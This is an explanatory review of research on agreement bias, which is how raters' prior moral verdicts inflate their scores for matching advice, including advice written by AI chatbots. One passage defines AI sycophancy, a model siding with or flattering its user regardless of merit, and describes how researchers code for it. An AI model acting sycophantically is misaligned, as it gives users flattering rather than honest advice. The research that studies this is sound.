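# Agreement bias in ratings of moral advice

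## What is being measured when people rate moral advice?

Moral advice is advice about what someone ought to do, or is allowed to do, in a particular case, such as whether to report a colleague who drinks at work or lend money to a brother who gambles. People ask friends, clergy, newspaper columnists and, increasingly, AI chatbots for such advice. To judge its quality, researchers usually ask other people to rate it.

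Raters usually have an opinion before they start. Someone who already thinks the brother should get no money may find advice to refuse him wiser or better argued than equally good advice to help him. If that happens often, the scores reflect the raters' opinions as well as the quality of the advice, and may reflect the opinions more.

### Why researchers ask for ratings

Moral questions have no answer key, and Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, contrast them with a medical dispute. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle the matter. No such test can settle a disagreement about a lie told out of kindness. Asking experts doesn't solve the problem, because the people with the best claim to moral expertise disagree about cases, about principles and about what morality is. Schuster and Kilov describe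 MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give advice on medical ethics from a professional ethicist's judgments. It needed one definitive answer for every training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, often the answers of crowd workers or experts. In 27, they evaluated the quality of the model's reasoning, nearly always with human assessors. Snoswell and colleagues object to treating any such standard as the truth, because reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems that are at all complex.

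Ratings of moral advice are useful mainly as a sign of reflective endorsement, meaning what a person would accept after informed and careful thought. A short online survey cannot observe that, so researchers measure approval at first sight instead. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of everyday advice on well-being, asked raters to imagine the advice-seeker following the advice consistently for the next few months, to draw out more reflective preferences. The idea is sensible, but a one-sentence instruction is a limited substitute for months of thought.

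*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to explain why people's initial approval of moral advice is not enough to judge its quality. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would not be good at mathematics, because it would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Similarly, an adviser that could guess what most people think about a case would please most of them, whatever the quality of its reasoning.

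Raters are usually lay people, who are easy to recruit and are also the people who will use the advice. They may miss subtle flaws, so Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) added business students and a panel of academics and clergy to the pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Expertise may help raters spot a bad argument, but experts still have opinions of their own.

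### What the advice contains and what the raters judge

A piece of moral advice contains a verdict on what is right or permissible in the case, and usually reasons for that verdict. It also has a manner, which includes its length, its tone, and how smoothly it reads.

The same verdict can rest on different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared human and model judgments on 500 short moral cases. Several models agreed closely with the human majority, but the models more often cited harm, safety and respect, while the people more often cited promises, trust and the particulars of the situation. Good reasons can also support opposite verdicts. For *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios with checklists written by experts in moral philosophy, experts wrote strong arguments for opposing conclusions in 30 cases. An AI judge scored both sets of arguments against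 the checklists, and they averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance.

The style of advice is hard to separate from its content. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of the human columnist's prose so that the two would sound alike, but acknowledged that participants still judged the advice and its delivery together. The reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style explained the AI's higher ratings in an earlier comparison of AI and human moral judgments.

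The questions researchers ask raters do not correspond exactly to these parts. "Is this advice correct?" is mostly about the verdict. "Is it well reasoned?" is about the reasons, "Is it trustworthy?" is partly about the adviser, and "Is it useful?" or "Is it wise?" could be about any of these. Meincke and colleagues asked raters how useful the advice was on a scale from 1 to 7. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, had Americans rate how moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct the advice was. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked ten questions about pairs of short moral judgments, including which author was more intelligent, which was the better person and which response the rater agreed with more. They averaged the ten answers into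 a single measure of quality, which therefore included agreement.

Other researchers try to measure the reasoning directly. Kilov and colleagues asked 590 lay judges five questions about pairs of answers, such as which better identified the morally important features of the case and which better combined its reasons into a clear conclusion. None of the five questions was about whether the conclusion was right. The wording of such questions matters a good deal. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), raters scored how well a specific rule follows from a general moral value, and the top score went to "convincing" reasoning from which the rule "intuitively follows". A rater who already accepts the rule will probably find that it follows intuitively.

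Reasoning quality here means how well the reasons are stated, how relevant and complete they are, and how well they connect to the verdict, whichever verdict that is. The connection to the verdict matters most. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into finding the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. On that account, the verdict has to fit the reasons given for it but doesn't have to match the rater's own view.

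### One dinner, two raters

In one everyday dilemma from *MoReBench*, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the guest has to decide whether to force themselves to eat it.

Suppose one adviser writes, "Eat it. Your friend went to this trouble for you, and the meal will be unpleasant for a few minutes. Turning it down would hurt them for longer. If they plan to cook for you again, mention beforehand what you like."

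Another adviser writes, "Don't force yourself. Your friend went to this trouble for you, and someone who cares about you wouldn't want you to suffer through dinner. If you pretend to like it, you'll get the same dish next time. Thank them warmly and tell them it isn't to your taste."

The two are about as good as each other. Each notices why the friend cooked, weighs one cost against another and ends with something practical to do. Now give both to Ruth, who thinks a guest should eat what a friend has made, and to Omar, who thinks friends should be honest about such things. These are their prior verdicts, the verdicts they held before reading the advice. Where the advice reaches the rater's prior verdict, it is a match. On a scale from 1 to 7, their scores might look like this:

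| | Advice to eat the meal | Advice to decline it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth (prior verdict: eat it) | 6 | 3 |
| Omar (prior verdict: decline it) | 3 | 6 |

These invented numbers show the pattern to look for. Each text gets a 6 from one reader and a 3 from the other, and since both read the same words, the difference must come from the readers. The agreement effect is the difference in rating between advice that matches the reader's own verdict and equally good advice that doesn't, which here is three points. The term doesn't imply that Ruth or Omar is making a mistake. Agreement bias is an agreement effect that is an error for the purpose the rating serves. Whether and when the effect is an error is disputed, since someone with good grounds for a verdict may have some reason to think less of advice that doesn't reach it.

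### What the agreement effect is not

The agreement effect, in which a person's verdict changes how they rate advice, is distinct from persuasion, in which the advice changes their verdict. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment on persuasion in which participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five and then gave their own judgment. The advice came from either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser, with or without an argument, and it shifted participants' judgments even when it gave no reasons. Researchers can easily confuse the two effects if they ask for a verdict only after participants read the advice. Suppose Omar reads the advice to eat the meal, changes his mind because of it and gives it a 6. His verdict will match the advice, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that he rated it higher because it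 agreed with what he already thought.

Source effects come from the rater's beliefs about who is giving the advice. Meincke and colleagues showed two groups of about 210 people the same pairs of answers to dilemmas from the New York Times column *The Ethicist*, one by the columnist and one by GPT-4. Participants who could see which was which found the AI's advice more useful in 46.8% of cases, compared with 53.7% for those who could not. The texts and their verdicts were identical in both groups, so the label accounts for the gap. Hiding the label doesn't fully remove source effects, because raters can guess the source. In the experiments reported in *A moral Turing test* (2026), people told human from AI justifications at a rate above chance, though below 75%.

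Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to side with or flatter its user regardless of the merits. Researchers can look for it without asking raters for their opinions. For example, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) includes a coding scheme that sorts advice by whether it challenges the user's action, affirms it explicitly, affirms it implicitly or does neither. The agreement effect is a rater's tendency to favor advice that matches their own view, and it can appear even when the advice comes from a columnist who has never heard of the rater. When the person rating the advice is also the person who asked for it, a sycophantic model will often produce advice that matches the rater's view.

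### Names for the psychology

Ruth may be showing what psychologists call myside bias, the tendency to evaluate or produce arguments in ways that favour one's existing opinion. It is related to confirmation bias, which Hofmann (2023), in *Biases in bioethics*, defines as focusing on information in a way that confirms one's preconceptions. Hofmann includes professional ethicists among those subject to such biases.

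Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by the wish to reach or keep a particular conclusion. Myside bias describes a pattern in people's judgments, and motivated reasoning is an explanation for that pattern that need not hold in every case. Ruth would give the same scores in either of two cases. She may want to keep believing that she was right to eat many bad dinners. Or she may have no stake in the matter but know several good replies to the argument for declining, which make it look weak to her.

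The halo effect occurs when one overall impression raises or lowers the scores on several supposedly separate scales. It would defeat the obvious remedy for a vague question, which is to ask more specific ones. If Ruth is pleased with the verdict, she may also rate the advice as thoughtful, trustworthy and well argued.

There are some signs of a halo effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants' ratings of the quality of human advice correlated with their other perceptions of it at between 0.32 and 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Answers to the ten questions used by Aharoni and colleagues were also consistent enough with one another to justify averaging them. Neither result proves a halo effect, because advice that is good in one respect is often good in others. Judges can also evidently separate some qualities. Among the six language models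 that Kilov and colleagues tested, only Llama 3.3 clearly beat the human answers at drawing its reasons into a conclusion, yet it had no clear advantage at identifying the important features. It is unclear how well judges separate these qualities when they dislike the verdict.

### A poll by another name

Ruth's and Omar's scores cancel out because there is one rater on each side, but a real panel seldom divides so evenly. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters share Ruth's prior verdict and give the same scores she did, while the other 30 share Omar's and score as he did. The advice to eat the meal then averages 5.1 and the advice to decline it averages 3.9. A researcher who sees only the averages will report that the first adviser is better by 1.2 points. If the proportions were reversed, the second adviser would be rated higher by the same margin, even though neither text had changed.

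In general, let *p* be the share of raters whose prior verdict matches the first piece of advice, and suppose the rest match the second. Let *d* be the agreement effect, assumed equal for everyone, and let *Q* be the real difference in quality, in rating points. The gap between the two averages is then

*Q* + *d* × (2*p* − 1).

If the two pieces of advice are equally good, *Q* is zero and the gap depends only on how many raters are on each side and how strongly they favour their own side. If the advice to decline is better by 0.6 points, the panel split 70 to 30 will still rate the advice to eat 0.6 points higher.

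Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish predicting how a population will judge a case from deriving a judgment validly from moral principles. A model can succeed at either task while failing at the other. The share *p* belongs to the first task, and an opinion poll on the dinner would have found it for less money and with no advice to read. To the extent that scores follow prior verdicts, then, a rating study is an opinion poll on those verdicts. The researcher cannot tell how large that extent is from the average scores alone, because they give one number for the gap and leave *Q*, *d* and *p* all unknown.

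## Do people rate moral reasons higher when they support their own verdict?

People usually rate moral reasons higher when the reasons support their own verdict. Psychologists have tested this by recording people's verdicts and then asking them to score reasons on both sides. Most of the reasons are only a sentence or two long, so the results apply only indirectly to moral advice. The results still give a rough estimate of *d*, the agreement effect, which can't be estimated from average scores alone.

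### Choosing first and rating afterwards

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) ran the closest test with moral cases, in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*. Participants read a dilemma with two options and chose one. They then rated reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and chose again. They gave higher ratings to reasons that supported their first choice, whatever strategy they said they had used to make it.

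Most participants also kept their first choice, whichever reasons they saw. People who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the differences were consistently small. The first choice accounted for most of the variance in the final choice, and participants' ratings of the reasons accounted for relatively little. The reasons may still have influenced the final choice, because the ratings leaned towards the first choice, so the two overlap as predictors, and people may already have had the reasons in mind when they first chose.

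*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019) used much the same procedure on policy questions with 3,001 people in the United States. The study covered five issues on which many people have no settled opinion: fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, the gold standard and standardized tests in schools. Each issue had eight reasons on each side, which participants rated from 1 (worst possible reason) to 9 (best possible reason). Of the 1,000 people who rated both sides, 85 switched positions. People who saw only opposing reasons were about twice as likely to switch.

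Among people who kept their position, the main result is a 3.58-point gap between supporters and opponents of a policy, which is twice the agreement effect, *d*. *Q* is again the real difference in quality, here between the reasons for the policy and the reasons against it. Supporters rate the reasons for it higher by *Q* + *d*, and opponents by *Q* − *d*. Subtracting one from the other leaves 2*d*, so *d* is about 1.8 points.

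A second comparison in the same experiment gives nearly the same answer. People who saw only reasons for their own side rated them 1.78 points higher than other people rated reasons against theirs. The two estimates are also close on most of the individual issues:

| Issue | *d* from people who rated both sides | Gap between people who rated one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Fracking | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Animal testing | 1.7 | 1.3 |
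| Drone strikes | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gold standard | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standardized testing | 2.3 | 2.2 |

These figures leave out everyone who switched sides, which makes the effect look larger than it is. People who found the opposing reasons convincing were the most likely to switch, and the switchers showed no significant preference for their original side. Including the 85 switchers lowers *d* to about 1.7. The same selection effect weakens the claim by Stanley and colleagues that biased ratings probably explain why people keep their original side. If people chose whichever side they had rated higher, there would still be a gap among those who stayed but not among those who switched.

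On a seven-point scale, 1.7 points out of nine is about 1.2 points. That is well short of the three points in the invented scores for Ruth and Omar, but it is enough to matter, because a panel split 70 to 30 would rate the majority's advice about half a point higher than equally good advice on the other side.

### Had they already weighed the reasons?

This gap could arise without bias. Someone who has thought about the death penalty for years may have judged some of the usual arguments weak and formed a view accordingly. When that person gives the same arguments low ratings in an experiment, the ratings may reflect the judgments that led to the verdict rather than the verdict itself. Stanley and colleagues chose less familiar issues partly for this reason, and also asked participants how much they knew about the issue, which of the reasons they had considered before, and how they had made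 their first choice.

The gap remained in all of these checks. Adjusting for knowledge and the novelty of the reasons lowered *d* from 1.8 to about 1.6 among people who rated both sides and kept their choice. Among these people, the 234 who said they had first chosen without relying on any reasons still rated the reasons for their own side about 1.4 points higher.

So earlier deliberation explains at most part of the gap. However, the verdict and the ratings may share a cause. A person who cares deeply about animals may object to animal testing on instinct and then find reasons about animal suffering especially strong. The same value would produce both the verdict and the rating, without either distorting the other. Because participants picked their own sides, the experiment cannot separate this from an effect of the verdict itself.

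### The search for flaws

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, tried to explain how a person's verdict could change their rating of an argument. They started from an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it does not. Each side was more convinced by the study that supported its view.

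Edwards and Smith proposed that people scrutinize arguments more when the arguments conflict with their beliefs. Reading any argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, the reader accepts it more or less as it stands. If it conflicts with them, the reader deliberately searches memory for material against the premise or the conclusion, and rates the argument lower because of what they find. Ruth, reading the advice to decline the meal, might recall a friend who took such honesty badly. She would have no reason to look for cases in which eating out of politeness ended badly.

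One rival explanation was that people have more arguments for their own side stored in memory. Another, suggested by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, was that they search for support for their preferred conclusion whichever argument they are reading. On either account, welcome and unwelcome arguments should prompt about the same amount of thought. If Edwards and Smith were right, unwelcome arguments should take longer to read and produce more thoughts, most of them objections.

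Researchers first surveyed the opinions of 112 students at the University of Michigan. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated 14 arguments on seven issues, including abortion, hitting children and the death penalty. Each argument had one premise and one conclusion. One was that the death penalty should stay because an executed person can never commit another crime. The instructions stressed that students should judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether they thought it was true.

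On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated opposing arguments about half as strong as those they agreed with. That implies a gap of roughly two points on the seven-point scale, larger than the gap for the less familiar policy questions. The students also spent significantly longer reading the opposing arguments on the same five issues.

After the ratings, the students had three minutes per issue to list whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. On the same five issues, they listed more objections when the conclusion went against their own view, but the total number of thoughts rose significantly on only three of them.

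Reading time is better evidence for the proposed search for objections than the students' lists of thoughts are. The students read the arguments before rating them but listed their thoughts afterward, so some of the objections they listed may have been justifications for a low score. However, people may also read an argument slowly because it is new to them, and Edwards and Smith did not measure familiarity separately. They thought this explanation unlikely because people who read for longer also tended to list more thoughts.

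Stanley and colleagues suspected that stating a position at the start of a session might put people on the defensive, because changing it would mean admitting a mistake. Edwards and Smith found the effect even though their students had stated their positions weeks before the ratings, in what looked like a general opinion survey.

### Emotional conviction

Strong feeling and knowledge tend to go together, so Edwards and Smith ran a second experiment to separate them. They tested 212 students at Brown University on facts about the death penalty and kept those with middling scores. Of these, 85 later rated one argument, that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. Some held their view with strong feeling and others did not, although their views were equally extreme.

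Supporters of the death penalty again rated the argument much weaker than opponents did. Supporters listed about four objections each, compared with about one from opponents. Supporters with high conviction listed more objections than other supporters and repeated themselves more. Among opponents, conviction made no difference to the number of supporting thoughts. Conviction affected the ratings less than it affected the objections, and the test of whether it widened the gap in ratings between supporters and opponents fell just short of significance.

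In a rating study, raters who feel strongly about a case may therefore give somewhat lower scores to advice they reject, but the effect doesn't depend on strong feeling. The role of motivation is still unclear. The result for conviction suggests that people were defending something they cared about, but a person could also search harder for flaws in an argument simply because its conclusion looks false.

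### Rejecting one's own argument

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The selective laziness of reasoning*, changed people's apparent verdict while keeping the argument the same. Participants solved a series of reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then judged other people's arguments about the same problems. In one case the experimenters secretly presented a different answer as the participant's own, and the participant's real answer and argument as somebody else's.

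Some participants noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who did not, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in another. A difference in values or background knowledge can't explain this, because the same person wrote and judged the argument.

However, the swapped argument both contradicted what participants took to be their own answer and seemed to come from a stranger. Either change could have made them more critical. The problems were also logical ones with correct answers, and participants had little reason to care which answers were right. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people examine arguments selectively, but it does not measure the agreement effect in moral judgment.

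The study also gives some evidence that the extra scrutiny helps people catch real mistakes, since participants were more likely to reject their own argument if its answer had been wrong. In a moral case, nobody can check the answer in this way. If Ruth finds three objections to the advice to decline dinner, we can't tell from the number alone whether she has found real flaws or only kept looking until she had enough objections.

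### A preference for one-sided reasoning

Baron (1995), in *Myside bias in thinking about abortion*, found a different influence on how people judge moral thinking, a preference for one-sided arguments. He asked college students to evaluate notes that hypothetical students had made for a class discussion on the morality of early abortion. Some notes had arguments on only one side, and others had arguments on both. Most of the students rated the one-sided notes as better, even when those notes opposed their own view.

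Agreement alone cannot explain a preference for one-sided notes that oppose the student's own view. A student who only wanted support for that view should prefer balanced notes, which concede something to it. Baron concluded that myside bias comes partly from people's beliefs about what good thinking is. The students who preferred one-sided notes also tended to write them. They may have thought that preparing for a discussion meant making a case, as a debater would.

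In a rating study, an evenly divided panel would cancel out agreement effects but not a preference that both halves share. Advice that ignores the friend's feelings might then be rated higher than advice that takes them into account, and the researcher would attribute the difference to quality. However, Baron's students were not judging advice, and raters may want more balance from an adviser than from someone preparing for a discussion.

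### Where the effect is weaker or missing

Edwards and Smith found no significant agreement effect on two issues, the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. They suggested that students knew and cared less about these issues, but their own figures give this little support. Students said they knew almost as little about adoption by gay and lesbian couples, and they felt no more strongly about the death penalty in general than about alcohol checks, yet both of those issues showed large effects. The later experiment on unfamiliar policies also makes lack of knowledge an unlikely explanation. With only about 30 students in each comparison, the exceptions may have had more to do with the particular arguments, which students rated fairly weak on average.

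Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and Cress (2016), in *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias*, examined whether the effect depends on how extreme an argument is. Their topics, online university courses and learning on mobile devices, are controversial among teachers but hardly moral questions. Across four samples, 349 people could read six arguments of 43 or 44 words and rate how convincing they were from 1 to 6. Experts had ranked the arguments from the most extreme against to the most extreme in favour.

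Jirschitzka and colleagues fitted a line to each person's ratings across the six arguments and allowed it to bend between the two sides. A person's attitude could then affect the ratings differently on each side. In simplified notation, the effect of attitude on the rating of a particular argument is

*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂.

Here *b*₀ is the effect for the most extreme argument against. *x*₁ is the distance from that argument, increasing up to the mildest argument against and staying fixed for all arguments in favour. *x*₂ is zero for all arguments against and grows as the arguments in favour become more extreme. If *b*₂ is positive, attitude affects ratings of strongly favourable arguments more than ratings of mildly favourable ones.

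It was positive in all four samples and significant in three. Every argument in favour showed an agreement effect in every sample. The arguments against showed one in only three of twelve tests, and *b*₁ was never significant. People who liked online courses rated arguments for them much higher than sceptics did, but the two groups often rated arguments against them similarly.

One possible reason is that the samples contained few firm opponents. Average attitudes ranged from the middle of the scale to clearly favourable, and firm opponents might have rated the criticisms much higher. Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against using a single value of *d* for every text. If one piece of advice produces a large agreement effect and the other a small one, the effects will not cancel out even on an evenly divided panel.

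### Replications and unstable verdicts

The central finding has held up outside the United States. In *اثرناپذیري تصمیم هاي اخلاقی از دلیل هاي منطقی*, Ahmadi used the dilemma study's design in Iran and also found that people rated supporting reasons above opposing ones and that few changed their decision. Ahmadi concluded that rational reasons do not help to change moral decisions. That goes too far, because a few participants did change theirs.

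Some earlier researchers reported a "backfire effect", in which opposing evidence makes people surer of their original belief. Stanley and colleagues found no sign of it on any of their five issues. After reading only opposing reasons, people became slightly less confident in their views on fracking and animal testing, and their confidence did not change significantly on the other three issues. People did become more confident on four issues after reading reasons for both sides, as one would expect if they gave more weight to the reasons they already liked.

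Recent work cited by Kim (2025) in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* suggests that people don't always resist unwelcome evidence. Kossowska and colleagues found more resistance among people with extreme political views, on both the left and the right, according to ISSEP's *Facts Won’t Save Us*. Both sources concern persuasion rather than how people rate moral reasons.

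Verdicts also change without any new argument. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Those who changed their judgment between the first and second occasions were more likely than others to change it again by the third. Only a small proportion of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about the case or discussed it with someone. Some of the switching in the choose-and-choose-again experiments may therefore be ordinary wavering rather than a response to the reasons. Wavering also makes a rater's recorded verdict an imperfect measure of what they think. This usually makes an agreement effect look smaller, because some raters are put in the wrong group.

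### From single reasons to whole pieces of advice

None of these experiments asked people to rate a complete piece of moral advice. The students in Edwards and Smith's study spent about 12 seconds reading each argument, but an adviser's answer may be several paragraphs long and include more than one reason, some sympathy and a practical suggestion.

The agreement effect could be smaller for such a text because good advice usually includes a concession to the other side. Both invented answers about dinner begin by mentioning the trouble the friend has taken, so Ruth and Omar each find something to approve of in the answer they reject. Raters may also give credit for a warm tone or a useful suggestion, whatever their own verdict.

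But there are also reasons to expect a larger effect. Stanley and colleagues had participants rate each reason separately, whereas raters often give advice a single score, and a reader who dislikes the verdict may mark down everything that leads to it. A longer text also gives a determined critic more premises to attack. The wording of the question probably matters as well. Edwards and Smith found a large effect even though they told their students to set the conclusion aside. Raters of moral advice often have to say whether it is correct, which invites them to consult their own verdict.

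The size of *d* depends on the raters, the texts and the question, so it has to be measured in the same study as the scores. A researcher can't subtract the 1.2 points from the policy experiment from the scores in a study of advice.

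## Is it prior belief or political loyalty that shifts the rating?

Edwards and Smith set out to explain a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who gave 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Half of the students read that the before-and-after study had found a deterrent effect and that the comparison of neighbours had not. The other half read about the same methods with the results swapped.

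Each side thought the study that supported its view was better conducted, whichever method it used. Swapping the methods rules out the explanation that one was simply better, but it doesn't show why a student would mark down a method for giving an unwelcome answer. A supporter of the death penalty may have been sure that executions deter murder and assumed that a study finding otherwise was flawed, as anyone would distrust bathroom scales that showed a loss of ten kilos overnight. Or the supporter may have been defending their side in a political dispute.

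Anyone who collects ratings of advice needs to know whether prior belief or political loyalty shifts them. If it is political loyalty, a researcher could guard against the bias by hiding party cues and recruiting equal numbers from each party, and ratings of most everyday moral cases would be fairly safe. Those precautions do little if the cause is prior belief, and ratings of advice about a bad dinner are then as open to bias as ratings of an argument about the death penalty.

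### Where the two explanations disagree

The belief explanation is that people rate an argument by how plausible they find its conclusion, whatever their political allies think. The loyalty explanation is that they rate it by whether the conclusion helps or harms a group they belong to, which need not be a political party. Researchers at Yale's Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how group values affect beliefs about public risks, doubt that many people define themselves by ideology. But people do have ties to others who share their values, and political outlook is a decent proxy for those ties.

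Because party and belief usually go together, both explanations usually predict the same scores. They differ in a few situations:

| Situation | If belief shifts the rating | If loyalty shifts the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters hold the same view but support different parties | Similar ratings | Different ratings |
| Two raters support the same party but hold different views | Different ratings | Similar ratings |
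| The issue has no party line | The effect remains | The effect disappears |
| A rater hopes the conclusion is true but expects it to be false | Lower rating | Higher rating |

PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports a related study of Trump and Clinton supporters, some of whom expected the other candidate to win. People were most likely to change their beliefs when new polls pointed to the outcome they wanted. In both groups, most of those who expected their candidate to lose gave no extra weight to polls that confirmed this expectation.

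So what people want can matter separately from what they believe. The study is weaker evidence about ratings of quality, though, because it measured how people revised a forecast, and a person can barely change a forecast while still admitting that the poll was good.

### Why swapping the result doesn't settle it

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two most common designs in this field often cannot show that political motivation changed anyone's reasoning. In one, which they call "outcome switching", researchers describe identical methods to everyone and vary whether the result is politically welcome, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did. In the other, "party cues", everyone reads the same information but researchers vary which party endorses it.

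Both are proper randomized experiments, but concluding that motivation caused a difference in ratings also requires assuming that the random assignment affected ratings only through motivation, an assumption called excludability. Swapping the result breaks this assumption, because a result that is unwelcome to a supporter of the death penalty is usually also one that the supporter finds hard to believe. The ratings therefore can't show whether motivation or disbelief mattered.

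Party cues have a similar flaw. Suppose a researcher shows Omar the advice to decline the meal and says that a commentator from the party he opposes wrote it. He may rate it lower out of loyalty to his own party. He may also rate it lower because he believes, rightly or wrongly, that commentators from the other party give poor advice, in which case he is using the label as information about the source.

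The critique shows that many experiments, including some that people often quote as proof of political tribalism, are compatible with either explanation. It doesn't show that loyalty has no effect.

A better design would make the welcome and the unwelcome message equally plausible to the reader. Suppose a researcher asks people to guess last year's murder rate with a figure they think is as likely to be too low as too high. The researcher then tells them the true figure is higher. By their own estimate, that message is as likely to be true as its opposite. If people still trust it more when it suits their party, plausibility can't be the reason. Moral verdicts aren't numbers, so raters can't choose a midpoint in the same way. The nearest equivalent would be a panel of raters who are undecided about the case, but they would have no prior verdicts for the advice to agree with.

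### Belief compared with argument quality

Deans-Browne and Singmann took up a more modest question in three experiments published in *Cognition* in 2025, comparing how much a rating depends on the rater's belief with how much it depends on the argument's quality. According to *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), participants said how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and rated the quality of arguments about them. The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence. The bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

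In the first experiment, participants rated the good arguments higher, but belief affected their ratings roughly three times as much as quality did. In the second, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The results were the same in either order, so stating a belief first hadn't caused the effect. This suggests that researchers can record raters' own verdicts before showing them the advice without creating the bias.

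The third experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Some of its bad arguments appealed to an authority, and others were inconsistent, giving evidence both for and against their conclusions. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions of the inconsistent argument used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics.

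Hedrih takes this as confirmation that prior beliefs drove the ratings. It does show that the sentences themselves didn't drive them. But keeping the text and switching the conclusion is another case of outcome switching. Because the comparison is between left-leaning and right-leaning people, political loyalty would produce the same pattern.

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (2024), Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues had 152 Americans rate their belief in eight claims on a seven-point scale, then rate one 75-word argument about each claim on a six-point scale. For each extra point of belief in a claim, participants rated arguments for it 0.30 points higher and arguments against it 0.35 points lower. Between the two ends of the belief scale, that is a difference of about 1.95 points on average.

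Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) told 112 people to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion, and found a smaller effect (*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*). The table compares the effect of moving from one end of the belief scale to the other with the gap between good arguments and each kind of bad one.

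| Experiment | Kind of bad argument | Effect of quality | Effect of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues | Appeal to authority | 1.45 | 1.95 |
| Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues | Inconsistent evidence | 0.79 | 1.95 |
| Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues | Inconsistent evidence | 0.68 | 1.2 |

Prior belief has a larger effect than argument quality in every row, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. The factor depends heavily on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. If they had included plain nonsense, quality might have had the larger effect. These ratios therefore describe one set of materials, and it would be a mistake to apply them to moral advice.

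The comparison is also between the most convinced believers and the most convinced disbelievers. Two people who lean mildly in opposite directions are two steps apart on the belief scale. At the 2024 rate, their ratings of the same argument would differ by about 0.65 points, which is less than the gap between a good argument and an inconsistent one. Raters would have to be more than four steps apart before the difference exceeded the gap between a good argument and an appeal to authority. A panel with mild opinions can therefore still judge the quality of arguments fairly well.

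Deans-Browne and colleagues found no sign that the effect of belief depended on the type of argument. Good arguments gained about as much from agreement as bad ones. This suggests researchers can't remove the agreement effect just by choosing better-written advice.

In the memory study, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested one way belief might raise a rating without political loyalty. When people read an argument they agree with, they may recall related knowledge and credit the argument with points that aren't in it. If so, they should later misremember those points as part of the text. A surprise memory test showed no such general pattern, and beliefs seemed to influence memory only when the test was hard. People may still look harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with, but either prior belief or political loyalty could cause that.

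The effect of belief also appears outside the United States. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) report that 840 adults in the United Kingdom rated identical arguments about immigration according to their existing attitudes. But attitudes to immigrants are partly a matter of political identity, so this result doesn't separate prior belief from political loyalty either.

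### Belief and party in the same model

In a working paper on disbelief in human-caused climate change, Bago and colleagues object that the evidence for political loyalty doesn't account for how closely partisanship and prior beliefs overlap. One remedy is to measure both and include them in the same statistical model, as the preprint *Simple Logic Warnings Improve Climate Argumentation Across Prior Beliefs and Political Identities* does in three studies with 3,000 people in all. The researchers gave each side of the climate debate both logically strong and logically weak arguments. In neutral contexts, prior belief influenced whether people judged an argument strong far more than party or logic did.

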